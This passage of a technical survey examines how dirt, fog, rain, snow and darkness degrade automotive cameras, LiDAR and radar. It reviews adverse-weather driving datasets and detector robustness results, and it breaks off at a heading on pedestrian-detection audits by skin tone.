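### How dirt affects an image

The spots may have done so little harm because the camera lens focuses on the road, not on the windscreen. Light from each point in the scene passes through a patch of the windscreen about as wide as the lens opening. If the opening is 3 millimetres wide, a 1-millimetre speck blocks at most 11 percent of the light from any point and slightly darkens part of the image. A lump of mud wider than the opening blocks all the light from some directions and can hide a pedestrian completely, while the rest of the image stays sharp.

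A thin film of dust, frost or condensation lets light through but scatters it, so every part of the image receives some light from elsewhere in the scene. Suppose a pedestrian has a brightness of 0.1, the background behind them 0.2 and the scene as a whole 0.5. If a film scatters half the light evenly, the pedestrian's brightness becomes 0.30 and the background's 0.35. The background was twice as bright as the pedestrian and is now only 17 percent brighter. Fog has a similar effect, but a film also obscures objects right in front of the car. A low sun or oncoming headlights make the loss of contrast worse by adding light to scatter.

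Water drops on the glass also bend light, so each one shifts or distorts part of the image. A drop can run down the glass between frames.

A camera's position also affects how dirty it gets. A front camera usually sits behind the windscreen, where the wipers can clean the glass. Surround-view cameras, which cover the area close to the car, are mostly exposed to dirt and spray. They often have wide-angle fisheye lenses with small openings, so a speck that hardly affects a front camera can block much more of their view.

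### Detecting dirt on a lens

A car must detect that a camera is dirty to clean it at the right time. *WoodScape* (2019), a dataset of fisheye images from surround-view cameras, made detecting soiling a separate task. A model must identify whether an image contains opaque soiling, usually mud or dust, and whether it contains transparent soiling, usually water or ice. The categories overlap because water can also make parts of an image opaque.

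Uřičář, Křížek and colleagues (2019), in *SoilingNet*, trained a convolutional network to detect dirt on camera lenses and showed that one network can detect both dirt and objects, which saves computing power in a car. They also used a generative adversarial network to create more training images of dirty lenses, and report that this worked. Generating these images is much easier than collecting them on the road and labelling them by hand, but a generator trained on a few kinds of dirt probably won't produce others, such as road salt or squashed insects.

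Das, Křížek and colleagues (2020) argue in *TiledSoilingNet* that a cleaning system needs the location of the dirt, which a label for the whole image doesn't give. They divide the image into tiles and estimate how much of each tile each type of soiling covers. If mud covers 50 percent of a tile and water 30 percent, their model is meant to give both figures, whereas a model that names only the main type would miss the water. The part of their network that estimates coverage is about ten times as fast as an equivalent part that labels every pixel.

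In *Soiling detection for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, Beránek, Diviš and Gruber (2025) compared several segmentation models, which label every pixel, with tile-based methods and found that segmentation performed better. They also found imprecise labels and data leakage in the WoodScape soiling data. Data leakage means that a model gets information about the test images during training, often because the training and test sets contain nearly identical frames.

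Data leakage is a particular risk with dirt. *Surround-View Cameras based Holistic Visual Perception for Automated Driving* (2022) notes that mud dries quickly and then stays in the same place in the image, unlike water or foam. If frames from one drive end up in both the training and the test set, a model can score well by memorizing the shape of one splash. High scores on the original data may therefore overstate how well a model would detect new dirt. Beránek and colleagues made a much smaller subset to fix these problems, and segmentation models trained on it reached comparable results in far less time.

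These scores measure how well a model finds dirt, not how many pedestrians a detector misses because of it. Uřičář and colleagues state that soiling degrades cameras much more than it degrades other sensors, which agrees with the grades in Zhang and colleagues' survey. The amount of dirt is only a rough guide to danger, because mud over 10 percent of an image may cover only sky or may hide a child about to step off the pavement.

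### Dirt on LiDAR and radar covers

Light passes through a LiDAR's window twice, so if a dirty window lets through a fraction $T$ of the light on each pass, the echo falls to $T^2$ of its clean-window strength. In clear air, the echo from a large object also falls with the square of its distance, so the maximum range is proportional to $T$. A layer of dust that lets half the light through roughly halves the range. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment in which dust cut the range by 75 percent, and that layer would have let through about a quarter of the light.

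The loss is most serious for dark objects. Bijelic and colleagues give their Velodyne LiDARs a clear-weather range of 120 metres for targets that reflect 80 percent of the light, but only 50 metres for targets that reflect 10 percent. A window that lets half the light through cuts the 50-metre range to about 25 metres.

Radar tolerates dry dirt better. AAA notes that carmakers often place it behind a plastic bumper cover, and that radio waves pass through dirt and insect remains with little loss. A continuous film of water or a layer of wet snow is more of a problem because it absorbs and reflects radio waves much more strongly than dry dust does.

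### Cleaning

A soiling detector is more useful if it can distinguish between types of soiling, because they need different treatment. Wipers remove water from a windscreen, but few surround-view cameras have them. A jet of washer fluid can loosen mud, and compressed air can blow away the drops left behind. Heating melts ice and clears condensation, but it can bake mud onto the glass.

Cleaning a camera can briefly make its view worse. *Surround-View Cameras based Holistic Visual Perception for Automated Driving* counts detergent foam as a type of soiling. A car that washed all its cameras at once could lose much of its view for a moment, so cleaning them one at a time is safer.

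Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, says in *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) that an automated cleaning system with heating elements keeps its sensors clear, so its cars don't have to pull over. It also tests its cars in winter conditions on closed courses. The company gives no measurements of how much dirt the system removes, how long this takes or how well the cars detect objects in the meantime. Such figures would be useful because all five of the RAV4's collisions in AAA's test happened with the wipers running.

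## Driving data recorded in real fog, rain and snow

Recordings from public roads contain much of what chambers and simulators leave out, including how people drive and dress in bad weather. To count a detector's misses on these recordings, researchers first need to know which objects were present, but people can't see everything in the images either.

### Labelling what nobody can see

If fog hides a distant car from both the annotator and the detector, the car gets no label and the detector's miss isn't counted. Labels based only on the foggy image therefore make detectors look better than they are.

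The makers of ACDC, the Adverse Conditions Dataset with Correspondences, dealt with this by driving each route twice. They recorded 4,006 images on Swiss roads in fog, rain, snow and darkness, about a thousand of each, and drove the same routes in good conditions. A program then paired each adverse image with a clear one by GPS position. If $p_i$ are the positions on the first drive and $r_j$ those on the clear one, the program finds the pairing $A$ that minimizes

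$$\sum_i \lVert p_i - r_{A(i)} \rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad A(1) \le A(2) \le A(3) \le \dots$$

The condition keeps the pairs in driving order. If a route crosses the same junction twice, the program could otherwise match an image from the first crossing with one from the second.

Annotators first labelled what they could identify in the adverse image, then used the clear image to label more. A mask marks the regions they could label only with the clear image. These regions make up 7.5 percent of all pixels, and another 7.5 percent have no label.

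A clear photograph from another day shows the same kerbs and buildings but different cars and people, so it is most reliable for labelling the road and its surroundings. Neighbouring video frames are more useful for moving objects, as is the laser data that Brödermann and colleagues gave their annotators for MUSES.

3D boxes have a similar problem because annotators usually draw them on the LiDAR scan, which fog and snow also degrade. The objects that a LiDAR detector misses are therefore the ones most likely to lack a box.

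### The main datasets

Most driving datasets contain little bad weather. BDD100K, a collection of 100,000 video clips from American roads, has segmentation labels for 10,000 images, and only 1,346 of those show fog, rain, snow or night.

Several groups have therefore sought out bad conditions. WildDash 2 gathers difficult road scenes from many countries. CADC comes from winter drives in Waterloo, Canada, and Boreas from a year of repeated drives along one route in Toronto. RADIATE, from Scotland, has its boxes on radar images, which avoids the problem with LiDAR labels. K-Radar, from South Korea, includes height in its radar data. In the table, "panoptic" labels give every pixel a class and separate each car or person from the others.

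| Dataset | Sensors | Size | Conditions | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDD100K | Camera | 100,000 clips, one labelled frame in each | Mostly clear or cloudy; some rain, snow and night, very little fog | 2D boxes; segmentation for 10,000 images |
| WildDash 2 | Camera | About 5,000 images | Many kinds of hazard, including bad weather | Panoptic |
| ACDC | Camera | 4,006 adverse images and 4,006 clear ones | Fog, rain, snow, night | Panoptic |
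| Seeing Through Fog | Several cameras, LiDAR, radar | About 12,000 road scenes and 1,500 from a fog chamber | Fog, rain, snow, clear; day and night | 2D and 3D boxes |
| CADC | Eight cameras, LiDAR | 7,000 frames | Snow and winter roads | 3D boxes |
| Boreas | Camera, LiDAR, radar | Over 350 km | Sun, rain, snow, night | Precise vehicle positions; 3D boxes for a part |
| RADIATE | Cameras, LiDAR, radar | About 3 hours | Fog, rain, snow, clear, night | 2D boxes on radar images |
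| K-Radar | Cameras, LiDAR, radar | 35,000 frames | Fog, rain, snow, clear; day and night | 3D boxes |
| MUSES | Two types of camera, LiDAR, radar | 2,500 images | Fog, rain, snow, clear; day and night | Panoptic |

An extended version of ACDC, published in 2026, adds labels to 1,503 of the clear-weather images. Researchers can now test a model on the same roads with and without bad weather, which is the closest real data come to the controlled comparisons in artificial benchmarks.

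### Segmentation models trained on clear streets

Cityscapes and ACDC both come from central Europe, so they differ mainly in weather and light rather than in their streets. The table gives the mIoU on ACDC of four segmentation models trained only on Cityscapes. The last column gives their scores after training on ACDC images.

| Model | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night | All | All, trained on ACDC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
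| RefineNet | 46.4 | 52.6 | 43.3 | 29.0 | 43.7 | 65.3 |
| DeepLabv3+ | 45.7 | 50.0 | 42.0 | 25.0 | 41.6 | 70.0 |
| DeepLabv2 | 33.5 | 44.5 | 40.2 | 30.1 | 38.0 | 55.3 |
| HRNet | 38.4 | 44.8 | 35.1 | 20.6 | 35.3 | 75.0 |

HRNet trained on Cityscapes scores 80.4 on Cityscapes and 35.3 on ACDC. Training it on ACDC raises its ACDC score to 75.0, so the images still contain most of the information needed for segmentation. Most of the drop comes from domain shift, although some of the recovery may come from adapting to ACDC's camera rather than its weather.

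HRNet is also the worst of the four when trained on Cityscapes and the best when trained on ACDC, probably because a powerful network can overfit to Cityscapes. A version trained on both datasets scores 81.2 on Cityscapes and 74.8 on ACDC, which supports this explanation. A carmaker that ranks models by how well they transfer from clear-weather data may therefore reject the one that would perform best with suitable training data.

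Some losses in accuracy remain even after training on bad weather. DeepLabv3+, trained separately for each condition, reaches an IoU of 78 for people in snow and 71 in rain but only 54 in fog, probably because distant people are small and low in contrast. It segments pavements worst in snow, where a white pavement looks much like a white road.

Researchers can also use the masks of uncertain regions to test whether a model's confidence drops where the image is unreadable. The model may mark pixels as uncertain, which raises its score inside the mask and lowers it elsewhere. DeepLabv3+ scores 70.0 when it marks no pixels. Marking exactly the masked pixels would raise its score to 73.3, but marking pixels based on its own confidence lowers it to 67.8.

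### From clear American days to Swiss weather

Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, ran a similar test for 2D detection. They trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K and tested them, without any adaptation, on 3,563 other clear BDD100K images and on ACDC. They scored four classes (car, bus, truck and person) at an IoU threshold of 0.5.

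The table gives each detector's mAP on clear images, the percentage lost in each condition, and the average percentage kept, which Mahin and colleagues call the Weather Robustness Index. This index is the rPC calculated over four real conditions instead of artificial corruptions.

| Detector | Clear mAP | Loss in fog | Loss in rain | Loss in snow | Loss at night | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
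| YOLO11m | 68.2 | 0% | 24.1% | 24.4% | 53.6% | 75% |
| YOLOv8m | 67.0 | 0.2% | 24.6% | 23.3% | 52.8% | 75% |
| YOLOv8n | 60.2 | 0% | 29.4% | 23.5% | 57.5% | 73% |
| Faster R-CNN | 55.9 | 0% | 19.2% | 16.1% | 50.4% | 80% |
| DETR | 28.0 | 3.0% | 35.4% | 24.4% | 62.9% | 69% |

Faster R-CNN keeps the largest share of its score, but YOLO11m scores higher in all four conditions, for example 51.7 against 45.2 in rain. DETR, a transformer-based detector, loses the most, 62.9 percent, and also does badly on clear images. All five detectors trained with the same learning rate, ten times the rate DETR's designers used, so this DETR was probably poorly trained, and its result is weak evidence about transformers in general.

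The losses vary even more between classes. The next table shows them for YOLO11m, with the number of labelled objects in brackets.

| Class | Clear AP | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 83.1 | 0.6% (2,134) | 5.8% (7,197) | 0% (2,371) | 21.6% (2,000) |
| Person | 63.9 | 10.2% (238) | 23.6% (1,826) | 10.0% (778) | 34.6% (829) |
| Truck | 63.4 | 0% (401) | 21.3% (553) | 38.1% (173) | 91.0% (22) |
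| Bus | 62.3 | 0% (23) | 52.0% (200) | 58.2% (68) | 77.7% (57) |

mAP gives the four classes equal weight, so 23 buses count as much as 2,134 cars in fog. YOLO11m found 19 of the 23. With so few, the share it would find in the long run could plausibly be anywhere between about 63 and 93 percent. All five detectors did better on these buses than on the buses in clear weather, which offset a drop of 9 to 13 percent for people. A reader who sees only the average would conclude that fog does no harm, when it does harm the people most at risk on the road.

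### Why fog appeared harmless

Mahin and colleagues count any gain as a loss of zero, so the zeros in the fog column also include improvements. Faster R-CNN's mAP rose from 55.9 on clear images to 60.0 in fog. Fog doesn't help a detector, so the foggy images must have been easier in some other way.

ACDC images are less crowded than clear BDD100K test images, with an average of 6 or 7 objects of the four classes compared with about 13, based on the published object counts. Pathak and colleagues found that detectors perform better on degraded images that contain few objects. ACDC's emptier roads may therefore make all four conditions look less harmful than they are.

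Other differences lower the scores. The detectors were trained on American roads and tested on Swiss roads filmed with a different camera. The bus results suggest that this change has a large effect. In rain, the five detectors lost 51 to 68 percent of their score on buses, 21 to 27 percent on people and 6 to 15 percent on cars. Mahin and colleagues attribute the losses on buses to poor visibility and lighting. A difference in appearance between Swiss and American buses seems a more likely cause, because rain should hide a pedestrian long before it hides a bus. YOLO11m's precision on buses also fell from 67 percent in clear weather to 39 percent in rain, so it drew many false boxes. Some of these may be around trams, because the study leaves out the class that trams belong to.

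Mahin and colleagues also do not explain why they list 1,661 rain images when ACDC has only about 1,000. If the extra images include clear-weather ones, the true loss in rain is larger than the table shows.

In an earlier experiment, Michaelis and colleagues kept the country and the type of camera the same. They trained Faster R-CNN on clear BDD100K images and tested it on 725 images each of clear, rainy and snowy weather from the same dataset. It kept 99.3 percent of its score in rain and 84.9 percent in snow. (A separate model trained on daytime images kept 71.7 percent at night.) For the same type of detector, Mahin and colleagues report a similar loss in snow, 16 percent compared with 15, but a much larger loss in rain, 19 percent compared with under 1. Michaelis and colleagues warn that "rainy" images in BDD100K often show only wet roads. The difference in rain may reflect heavier rain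 in ACDC, the move to another country, or both.

Testing the five detectors on ACDC's labelled clear images would help separate the causes. Any drop from clear BDD100K to clear ACDC would come from differences in country, camera and traffic, and any further drop on the paired adverse images mostly from the weather.

### Confidence in bad weather

Mahin and colleagues also examined calibration, which is how well a detector's confidence matches its accuracy. If a detector is well calibrated, about 80 percent of the boxes to which it gives a confidence of 0.8 are correct. The expected calibration error sorts all $N$ boxes into $M$ groups by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence:

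$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

where $B_m$ is the set of boxes in group $m$. For the three YOLO detectors, the error never exceeds 0.022 in any condition. For Faster R-CNN it rises from 0.20 in clear weather to 0.28 in rain, and for DETR from 0.44 to 0.58 at night. Mahin and colleagues conclude that the confidence of YOLO detectors is more reliable.

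Calibration error can easily make a detector's confidence look more reliable than it is. Suppose a detector draws 950 boxes with a confidence of 0.01, all wrong, and 50 boxes with a confidence of 0.9, half of them wrong. Its calibration error is only about 0.03, although half of its confident detections are false. The measure also ignores objects that have no box. YOLO11m's calibration error was lower at night (0.014) than in clear weather (0.021), even though its mAP fell by more than half. A planner that relies on these confidence values would get no warning about pedestrians the detector missed.

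### Weather, place and traffic

Bad weather is more common in some places and at some times than others, so a comparison between fog and night images is partly a comparison between two kinds of road. Mahin and colleagues used almost equal numbers of fog and night images from ACDC, but the foggy ones contain 401 trucks and the night ones only 22. Switzerland bans most heavy lorries from driving at night, which may be one reason. The night images also contain more than three times as many people as the foggy ones.

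Most datasets record the type of weather but not its strength. In dense fog from Seeing Through Fog, the LiDAR detector PV-RCNN lost 40 percent of its AP for cars, while the camera-based detectors that Mahin and colleagues tested lost almost nothing on cars in ACDC's fog, except DETR, which lost 11 percent. The sensors and scenes differ, and the fog very probably does too, but neither result comes with a visibility in metres. CADC is a partial exception, as it grades snowfall by how many laser points a filter removes as snowflakes. This count describes what the LiDAR recorded and can't be converted directly into millimetres per hour.

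Driving datasets contain little extreme weather because it is rare and people avoid driving in it. Michaelis and colleagues could not test on real fog with BDD100K because its validation set has only 13 foggy images. One dataset covers violent rainfall, and its makers describe it as the first of its kind for segmentation. A low loss on an ordinary dataset therefore doesn't show that a model will work in extreme weather.

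### Do artificial corruptions predict real losses?

Michaelis and colleagues argue that models that do better on artificial corruptions also do better in real weather. They base this on Faster R-CNN models trained on standard images, on images repainted in the style of artworks, and on both together. They used Cityscapes for the artificial tests and BDD100K for the real ones. The fog column below shows results on Foggy Cityscapes at a visibility of 150 metres.

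| Training images | Cityscapes-C, all 15 corruptions | Simulated fog | Real snow | Real rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 12.2 | 18.7 | 23.6 | 27.6 |
| Repainted | 14.7 | 22.5 | 18.7 | 21.0 |
| Both | 17.2 | 26.2 | 24.2 | 28.0 |

Training on both standard and repainted images gives the best score in every column, which supports their claim. But it raises the score by about 40 percent in the two simulated tests and by only 1 to 3 percent in real snow and rain. Training only on repainted images beats standard training under artificial corruption but is clearly worse in real weather, because it lowers the score on clear images and the real weather was too mild for the added robustness to offset that loss.

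The size of the loss also differs between artificial tests and real weather. With standard training, Faster R-CNN keeps 85 percent of its score in real snow but 33 percent on Cityscapes-C. In simulated fog, it keeps 83 percent at a visibility of 600 metres, 69 percent at 300 metres and 51 percent at 150 metres. The losses are larger in the artificial tests partly because they include severity levels harsher than most real days, and partly because of the number of small objects in Cityscapes.

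Three versions of one detector are too few to settle whether artificial tests rank models correctly. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* compared many segmentation models and found a strong correlation between their average scores on artificial corruptions and on real bad-weather images. Some of that correlation is expected, because a generally better model tends to score higher on almost any test. The result still helps a carmaker that has to choose between models before it has recorded its own winter driving data. But even with a perfect correlation, the carmaker could only rank the models, not estimate how many pedestrians the best one would miss in heavy snow.

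## Perception at night and in low light

At night, most of the light comes from headlights, street lamps and shop windows instead of the sky, so parts of an image are nearly black while others are overexposed. The camera also collects far fewer photons. Darkening a daytime photograph therefore does not reproduce a night-time one.

### How much light a camera needs

The random variation of about $\sqrt{N}$ in $N$ photons gives a signal-to-noise ratio of $\sqrt{N}$, or 100 for 10,000 photons and 10 for 100.

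If a pedestrian's dark coat sends 100 photons to each pixel and the hedge behind it sends 110, the difference is 10 photons, but the random variation in the difference between two pixels is $\sqrt{100+110}$, or about 14. With a hundred times as much light, the difference is 1,000 and the variation only 145. A network can learn to reduce the noise by averaging over neighbouring pixels. Averaging over 100 pixels cuts the variation from 14 to 1.4, and the coat stands out clearly, but averaging over 4 pixels cuts it only to 7. Darkness therefore most affects the detection of distant pedestrians, because they cover few pixels.

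At twice the distance, a pedestrian lit by headlights receives a quarter of the light and covers a quarter as many pixels, so the camera collects a sixteenth as many photons from them. Low beams point downwards to avoid dazzling other drivers, so they light a pedestrian's legs first. If a camera first detects someone at 50 metres, a car that brakes at 5 m/s² after a half-second delay can stop in time only if it is travelling at 72 km/h or less. Automatic braking for pedestrians tends to work less well after dark.

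A longer exposure increases motion blur faster than it improves the signal-to-noise ratio. At 20 metres, a pixel that covers 0.02 degrees spans 7 millimetres, so a pedestrian crossing at 1.5 m/s moves about one pixel in 5 milliseconds and six pixels in 30. Lengthening the exposure from 5 to 30 milliseconds improves the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of only 2.4. If the car is turning at 20 degrees per second, the whole image smears by 30 pixels in 30 milliseconds.

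Tan, Xu and colleagues argue in *Night-time Scene Parsing with a Large Real Dataset* (2020) that image noise is negligible in city streets because lamps usually provide more than 10 lux at the camera. They consider over- and underexposure the main problem. They base the claim about noise on a visual comparison of a few images, but it is plausible for lit streets. It doesn't apply to unlit country roads.

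### Lamps, wet roads and colour

A headlight overexposes the pixels it covers and also brightens the area around them, because some of its light scatters inside the camera lens. Tan and colleagues found about as many overexposed areas in the daytime images of Cityscapes as in their own night images. In Cityscapes these areas are mostly sky, which is easy to label, whereas at night they are street lamps, headlights and traffic lights, which are hard to tell apart.

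On a wet road, each lamp has a long reflection, which a detector may mistake for another vehicle. The water reflects the car's own headlight beams forwards, away from the camera, so the road looks darker and lane markings fade. Colour is also less reliable at night, because sodium street lamps emit almost a single shade of orange, and a red traffic light that saturates every camera pixel it covers looks white in the middle.

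### Datasets recorded at night

*Map-Guided Curriculum Domain Adaptation and Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation for Semantic Nighttime Image Segmentation* (Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, 2020) describes Dark Zurich, a dataset recorded by driving the same routes several times in one day, from daylight through twilight into night. It has 3,041 daytime, 2,920 twilight and 2,416 night images without labels, which are useful for adapting a model to darkness in stages. Another 201 night images have labels for every pixel that annotators could identify.

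Annotators labelled Dark Zurich in the same two steps later used for ACDC, with a daytime image of each place as an aid. Of the 366.8 million labelled pixels, 90.2 million, or 25 percent, were unrecognizable from the night image alone. About 12 percent of all pixels have no label. When two people labelled the same 20 images, they agreed on 93.5 percent of the labelled pixels.

Sakaridis and colleagues also introduced the score that ACDC later adopted for models that mark pixels as unreadable:

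$$\text{UIoU} = \frac{TP + TI}{TP + TI + FP + FN + FI}$$

For a given class, $TP$, $FP$ and $FN$ are the correct, false and missed pixels, as in the ordinary IoU. Of the pixels of the class that the model marks as unreadable, $TI$ counts those that annotators couldn't read either, and $FI$ counts those they could.

Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021), in *ACDC*, tested this idea on DeepLabv3+ trained on night images. The model scored 59.2 with no pixels marked and 59.1 when they marked pixels using its own confidence. Marking exactly the pixels that people couldn't read would have raised the score to 67.1. This gain of about 8 points is larger than the 4 in fog and 1.5 in rain or snow, so marking these pixels accurately would help most at night.

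NightCity is larger, with 4,297 labelled images. Tan and colleagues took them from online dashcam videos recorded in cities such as Nagoya, Helsinki and Dubai. Two annotators labelled each image and a third compared the results. The first two disagreed on 9.8 percent of the pixels, and buildings were easy to confuse with the night sky. *Boosting Night-time Scene Parsing with Learnable Frequency* (2022) uses a revised version, NightCity+, which corrects labelling errors in the test images.

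Tan and colleagues chose only images without obvious motion blur for NightCity. Annotators couldn't identify 7.4 percent of the pixels, because the videos have no daytime counterparts to compare them with, and scoring ignores those pixels. A good score on NightCity is therefore little evidence that a model can handle blurred images or objects that people can't make out in the dark.

BDD100K has about 27,000 night images for detection, according to *Domain-Specialized Object Detection via Model-Level Mixtures of Experts* (2026). It has only 345 for segmentation, and Sakaridis and colleagues found severe labelling errors, such as sky labelled as building, in about 70 percent of them. Segmentation results on this night split therefore deserve little weight.

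### What models lose after dark

The detectors that Mahin and colleagues tested lost at least half of their mAP at night. For pedestrians, nearly all of the loss came from missed detections. YOLO11m's pedestrian recall fell from 55 percent by day to 36 percent at night, while its precision barely changed, from 75 to 74 percent. Its much larger loss on trucks is less certain because it is based on only 22 trucks, of which YOLO11m found 5.

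Segmentation accuracy also drops more for some classes than for others. The table shows the IoU of four versions of DeepLabv3+, each trained and tested on one condition in ACDC.

| Class | Night | Fog | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 94.7 | 93.8 | 92.8 | 91.9 |
| Car | 85.0 | 83.8 | 90.4 | 90.4 |
| Person | 67.4 | 53.5 | 70.8 | 78.2 |
| Sky | 84.2 | 98.2 | 98.6 | 97.6 |
| Vegetation | 76.1 | 87.7 | 94.2 | 92.0 |
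| Traffic light | 55.8 | 68.2 | 74.4 | 79.2 |
| Traffic sign | 54.4 | 71.7 | 75.9 | 74.5 |
| Truck | 8.3 | 69.3 | 67.7 | 61.7 |

Night hardly lowers the score for the road, which the headlights illuminate, but it does lower the scores for things that are usually unlit, such as trees and sky. Confusing trees with sky seldom endangers anyone, but missing a sign or a traffic light can. The low score for trucks may again be due to how few trucks are in the training data.

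### Missing light or unfamiliar images

Training on night images should recover accuracy lost because scenes look unfamiliar, but not accuracy lost because there is too little light. *BDD100K* (2018) reports a simple test in which each version of Faster R-CNN was trained on 30,000 images. The table gives AP averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. "Other times" includes dawn and dusk as well as night.

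| Training images | Tested by day | Tested at other times |
|---|---|---|
| Daytime | 30.6 | 23.6 |
| Other times | 25.9 | 25.3 |
| Random mix | 29.5 | 26.0 |

The detector trained on daytime images scores 7 points lower after dark. Training on images from other times instead raises the after-dark score by 1.7 points, and training on a mix of both raises it by 2.4. The detector trained without daytime images still scores slightly higher by day, which suggests that the darker images contain less usable information, although differences in traffic could also contribute.

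Training recovers much more of the lost performance in segmentation. HRNet scores 80.4 on Cityscapes, and the next table shows how much of the gap to that score it closes when trained on ACDC's images of all four conditions.

| Condition | Trained on Cityscapes | Trained on ACDC | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night | 20.6 | 65.3 | 75% |
| Fog | 38.4 | 74.7 | 86% |
| Snow | 35.1 | 76.3 | 91% |
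| Rain | 44.8 | 77.7 | 92% |

One reason for the difference is that BDD100K's day and night images come from the same country and similar cameras, whereas HRNet was tested on images from a new camera as well as in the dark. Another ACDC result supports this. DeepLabv3+ scores 25.0 at night when trained on Cityscapes and 59.2 when trained on ACDC's night images. Training it on ACDC's rain images, all taken by day, raises the night score to 46.0, giving more than half of the improvement without any night images.

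Recent models have reduced the share of night-time errors that seemed to come from missing light. *Rein++* (2025) keeps a large pretrained encoder fixed and trains a small number of added parameters. Trained only on Cityscapes, it scores 70.6 on ACDC's night images, higher than HRNet trained with night labels. It still does worse at night than in fog (76.4), rain (78.2) or snow (79.5). Its encoder, like other large ones, probably saw night images in pretraining, but the result still shows that ACDC's night images contain more information than HRNet could use.

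The same results suggest that artificial noise may be a poor stand-in for darkness. At the highest severity of shot noise on Cityscapes, *Rein++* scores 13.1 and an earlier model, HGFormer, scores 32.9. On real night images the order reverses, with 70.6 for *Rein++* and 52.7 for HGFormer. This comparison covers only two models, but choosing between them by their shot-noise scores would select the worse one for night driving.

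Night datasets also differ from one another. *PIG* (2024) warns that models trained on NightCity may not do well on other night images. Tan and colleagues' model scores at least 51.8 on NightCity but 45.4 on Dark Zurich. A model trained on night images may therefore not work well in a town with different street lighting. Labelling images from every town would be expensive, so researchers also try to adapt daytime models without new labels.

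### Does brightening the image help?

Brightening an image can't improve its signal-to-noise ratio. Multiplying every pixel by 100 turns a signal of 100 into 10,000, but it also turns random variation of 10 into 1,000, so the ratio stays at 10. Brightening can still help a person viewing the image, because screens show differences between very dark tones poorly. It might also help a detector by making a night image look more like the daytime images the detector was trained on.

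Enhancing night images before segmentation works poorly in practice. Tan and colleagues took ten segmentation models trained on Cityscapes and tested them on NightCity with and without an image-enhancement program. With enhancement, three models improved, one stayed the same and six got worse, including the four that had been best without it. PSPNet's score fell from 12.6 to 11.1, whereas training it on NightCity raised its score to 46.3. The program made dark areas clearer but overexposed areas worse, and its output didn't look like real daytime images.

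*DarkDriving* (2026) tests whether image enhancement improves detection, using a dataset of matching day and night images. With a YOLOv11 detector trained on COCO, SNR-Aware was the only enhancement method that improved detection at night. It had been trained on matching pairs from the same dataset, so it had learned what such dark scenes look like by day. That is closer to training on night data than to brightening images, and it requires image pairs that few carmakers have. Specializing a detector in one kind of daytime scene can evidently make it worse in the dark. After further training on the study's daytime images, the detector had an AP of only 16.6 at night, compared with 31.6 for the COCO version.

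### Low sun, tunnels and twilight

At sunrise, at sunset and near the end of a tunnel, there may be plenty of light, but the range of brightness is too wide for a single exposure. Suppose the light in a tunnel is 100 lux and the daylight beyond its exit is 50,000 lux. A white van outside that reflects 80 percent of the light is 8,000 times as bright as a coat inside that reflects 5 percent. If each pixel can record up to 10,000 photons and the exposure is just short enough to avoid saturating the pixels that image the van, each pixel that images the coat collects about one photon.

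A high-dynamic-range camera combines short and long exposures. An exposure 64 times as long collects 80 photons per pixel from the coat, for a signal-to-noise ratio of 9, while the short exposure preserves detail in the van. Objects that move between exposures can leave double edges. Many LED traffic lights flash too fast for people to notice, and a very short exposure can fall between two flashes and show the light as off.

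A camera that adjusts its exposure only after leaving a tunnel might take half a second to do so. In that time, a car at 80 km/h travels 11 metres.

Combining exposures is not enough when the sun is in view, because sunlight scattered in the lens or on a dirty windscreen reaches the same pixels as light from the rest of the scene. Suppose one pixel receives 100 photons from a coat and another receives 110 from a hedge. If glare adds 5,000 photons to each, the average difference stays at 10, but the random variation in that difference rises from about 14 to about 100. Software can subtract the average glare but not its random variation. US regulators have investigated crashes of partly automated cars in such glare.

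Benchmarks cover these situations badly. BDD100K tags images as "dawn/dusk", but the tag doesn't record whether the sun was in the picture or how much brightness varied across it.

### Raw images and other kinds of camera

A camera's processor normally compresses the sensor's readings, often 4,096 or more brightness levels, into 256 and smooths away noise to make the picture pleasant to look at. This can erase faint differences, such as those between a coat and a hedge. A detector that receives the raw readings can learn which differences to keep, but it needs raw images for training, which most driving datasets don't provide. It also can't recover light that the sensor never collected.

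Thermal cameras record the infrared radiation that warm objects emit, at wavelengths around 10 micrometres. They work without headlights, and glare from lamps hardly affects them. A pedestrian usually stands out well on a cold night and less well on a hot evening, when the road may be as warm as the pedestrian's clothes. Thermal images can't show the colour of a traffic light. Ordinary glass also blocks this radiation, so the camera has to sit outside the windscreen, where it gets dirty.

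In a fog-chamber test by Bijelic and colleagues, gated cameras, which light the scene with their own laser pulses, resisted glare from oncoming high beams. But the test covered distances under 30 metres, and the returning laser light weakens at longer range.

Each pixel in an event camera signals a change in brightness as soon as it exceeds a set percentage, rather than at fixed frame intervals. Bright and dark areas don't have to share an exposure time, which helps at tunnel exits, and fast motion causes little blur. However, random noise in the dark and flickering lamps trigger false events. If the car and a pedestrian are both standing still, the pedestrian produces almost no events, so the car would still need an ordinary camera or another sensor to detect the pedestrian before driving off.

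## Pedestrian detection by light, weather, age and skin tone

A detection score for pedestrians averages over everyone in the test images, so it can hide that a detector works well for adults and badly for children. To audit detectors for such differences, researchers label the people in existing driving images by group, run the detectors on the images and compare how many people the detectors miss in each group.

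### How an audit works

The usual measure is the miss rate, the share of labelled pedestrians that a detector does not find:

$$\text{MR} = 1 - \frac{TP}{TP + FN}$$

$TP$ is the number of pedestrians found, usually at an IoU threshold of 0.5, and $FN$ is the number missed, so the miss rate is 1 minus the recall. If a detector misses 30 of 100 children and 100 of 1,000 adults, the miss rates are 30 and 10 percent, and the gap is 20 percentage points.

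Auditors can't infer the cause of a detection gap between groups from the gap alone, because people in one group may more often be far away, in a crowd or in the dark. Auditors can exclude people who appear small or partly hidden and score day and night separately, but each step shrinks the sample. They also can't assign false alarms to a group, because a false alarm contains no pedestrian whose age or skin tone they could label.

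### Skin tone in BDD100K

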